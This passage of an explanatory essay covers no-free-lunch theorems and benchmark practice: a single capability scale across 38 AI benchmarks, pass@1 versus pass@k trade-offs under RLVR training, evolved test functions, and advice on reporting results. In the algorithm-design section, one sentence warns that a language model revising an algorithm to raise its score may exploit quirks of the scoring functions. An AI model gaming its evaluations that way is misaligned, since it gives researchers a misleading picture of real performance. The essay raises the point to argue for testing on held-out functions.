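The history of machine learning gives similar evidence. Ebtekar and colleagues cite an essay in which Richard Sutton writes that neural networks with few built-in assumptions far outperformed image-recognition methods based on hand-designed features. Methods with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this trend but distinguish building knowledge about proteins into a system from concentrating the system on proteins. A system may still benefit from concentrating on proteins even if it needs less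 and less built-in knowledge about them.

Both sides therefore agree that a finite system has to favour some distribution of tasks, but they disagree about how wide that distribution can be before specialised systems perform better. The theorems don't answer that question. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis himself called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### One capability scale for many benchmarks

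If general ability exists in practice, a model that does well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number per model can explain its results. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, though no model had taken every test. They fitted the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

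where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

If this formula held exactly, the more capable of two models would score higher on every benchmark, so reweighting the benchmarks could never reverse their ranking. Methods A and B from the first example could not both exist. Rankings therefore depend less on the weights when the formula fits the benchmark results more closely.

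The scale fits the benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. The mean $R^2$ was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The scale also predicted the length of the tasks a model could complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median $R^2$ was 0.62.

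But Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

These results are evidence that ability on one task is related to ability on another, which it would not be under a uniform distribution over target functions. They are weaker evidence about competing models from the same period, because the 179 models span several years in which developers improved almost everything at once, and this alone would make scores on different benchmarks rise together. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues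 estimated. With gaps this small, a strength in programming or vision can determine which model ranks first.

The study also cannot test Goldfeder and colleagues' main claim. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which would exclude a system that does only one thing, such as predicting protein structures. They acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single scale can fit general models' scores on such tasks without showing that those models would beat specialists.

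Even the combined scale depends on how people group problems into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles the weight of its questions, because the method counts each half as a separate benchmark.

### Success on the first attempt and after many attempts

The performance measure can reverse a ranking too. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This raises the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, known as pass@1. With many attempts per problem, however, the original model can overtake the trained one. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

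$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains the reversal by modelling training as a shift of probability between a fixed set of strategies. Suppose one strategy always solves eight of ten problems and never the other two, while a second strategy always solves those two and never the eight. Before training, the model uses each strategy half the time. Afterwards, it uses the first strategy 90% of the time.

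| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 93.0% |

The trained model does better than the original with one or two attempts and worse with three or more. The original is therefore the better choice for someone who can check answers automatically and make ten attempts, but the trained model is better if the first answer has to be usable.

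Liu defines a free lunch as a gain in pass@1 that makes no problem less likely to be solved. This is much stricter than the definition in the no-free-lunch theorems, which compares averages. The rise from 50% to 74% meets the theorems' definition but not Liu's, because the chance of solving each of the last two problems on one attempt falls from 50% to 10%.

Liu proves that no such free lunch exists exactly when we can give every problem a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted success. In the example, this happens if the eight problems have the same total weight as the other two. Every strategy and every mixture of strategies then has a weighted success of one half, so a gain on some problems must come with a loss on others.

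The condition always holds if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives a counterexample with three strategies and three problems:

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 96% | 96% | 100% |

A model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% solves the three problems with probabilities of 96%, 94% and 50%. If it switches entirely to the third strategy, these become 96%, 96% and 100%. None of the probabilities falls, and the average rises by about 17 percentage points.

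Developers can also limit the losses. If every problem in the ten-problem example must keep at least 60% of its original success rate, the model must use the second strategy at least 30% of the time, so pass@1 can be at most 62%. If no problem's success rate may fall, pass@1 stays at 50%.

Liu's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is stronger than the theorem. Even when the trained model must do worse on some problem, the original model is certain to overtake it on pass@k only if a further condition makes the loss fall on the hardest problems. The proof also assumes that training changes only how often a language model uses each strategy, so it doesn't apply if training improves a strategy or produces a new one. Liu makes no claims about particular language models beyond what published results show.

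### Algorithms for a stated class of problems

Van Stein and colleagues conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that optimisation researchers should design algorithms for particular classes of problems. They consider even the class of all continuous functions too broad to guide design. In their plan, a language model writes and revises candidate algorithms, and benchmark experiments show which components are responsible for good results. Researchers then group the test functions by measurable features, such as whether they have many peaks, and work out design rules for each group. These rules guide the next round of candidates.

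This proposal is not yet a finished method, but it addresses a real weakness. According to the paper, current language-model systems seldom show why a generated algorithm works, and benchmark studies often lack ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. Without ablations, an algorithm's high average score does not show which part of it to reuse.

An algorithm has to estimate a function's features from a sample of evaluations, and two functions can agree on the whole sample but have their maxima in different places. The altered functions in the almost-no-free-lunch theorem are an example. A feature is useful only if the same kind of search tends to work well on functions that share it, and checking this requires testing on functions that weren't used in the design. Without such tests, a language model that repeatedly revises an algorithm to raise its score may exploit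 peculiarities of the functions used for scoring.

### Test problems evolved to favour one algorithm

Someone who chooses the test problems can often determine which algorithm wins. Oltean (2021), in *Searching for a Practical Evidence of the No Free Lunch Theorems*, automated the choice of problems by evolving test functions instead of algorithms. The program ran a given pair of algorithms many times on each candidate function and kept the functions on which the first did best relative to the second.

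In one experiment, Oltean's program searched for functions on which one optimisation algorithm beats another. It built the functions from $x$ using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and exponentials, and the algorithms looked for low values of each function for $x$ between 0 and 1. Two of the algorithms differed only in typical step size, 0.01 or 0.001. In all 30 runs, the program found a function that favoured the larger steps, such as $-6x^3-x$. It never found one that favoured the smaller steps, and its best result was the constant function 0, on which the two algorithms tie. The program searched only short formulas, so functions that favour the smaller steps may still exist.

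In a second experiment, the candidate functions were arbitrary tables that gave each of 65,536 inputs one of 256 values. Oltean compared 16 algorithms that changed between one and 16 bits of the current input at each step, and treated the 16-bit version as equivalent to random search. This time the program found functions on which either member of a pair did better than the other. The largest advantage, reported as 583, was for random search over the algorithm that changed one bit.

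That number can't be an average difference in value, which is what the paper calls it, because the values differ by at most 255. It may be a total over the 100 runs of each algorithm, in which case random search was ahead by an average of about six points on a scale of 256. Choosing the function with the largest measured gap also tends to exaggerate the gap, because which function has the largest gap depends partly on luck. New runs on the chosen function would correct for this.

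The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that some functions favour random search. Finding them can take little effort, since ten generations were enough in Oltean's experiments. Researchers who try several benchmarks and publish the one on which their method wins make the same kind of selection, even if by accident.

### Reporting benchmark results

Researchers should decide on the problems, their weights and the main performance measure before comparing methods. They should also report where the problems came from and the budget, such as the number of evaluations or attempts. Ho and colleagues note that a language model's score can depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation it uses to answer.

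Scores for each type of problem are more useful than an overall average, because readers can apply their own weights. If method A leads by $d_1$ points on one type and B leads by $d_2$ on the other, the ranking flips when the first type's share is

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

If method A leads by 12 points on the first type of problem and method B leads by 3 points on the second, A has the higher average whenever the first type makes up more than 20% of the problems. Publishing this threshold beside the average would show how much the ranking depends on the mix of problems.

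Results for individual problems are better still, but Ho and colleagues found that many benchmarks do not provide them. They let readers see which problems a new method has made harder to solve, and splitting a benchmark in two need not change them. For language models, this means reporting the success rate on each problem before and after training, along with pass@1 and pass@k for values of $k$ that users can practically run.

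Results on individual problems also show whether a lead could be due to chance. Suppose two methods solve 62 and 58 of the same 100 problems, and they differ on only ten, of which the first method solves seven and the second solves three. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time, so the first method's lead could be due to chance.

A comparison should include random search or another simple baseline with the same budget. Van Stein and colleagues note that many new optimisation methods inspired by nature are minor variations on old ones, and that some can't compete even with random search. Any claim about why a method works should come with ablations.

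Finally, a claim that a method works on new tasks needs evidence from those tasks. A hospital that wants to use a model on its patients' records should test it on a random sample of those records and weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs and how much each kind of error matters.
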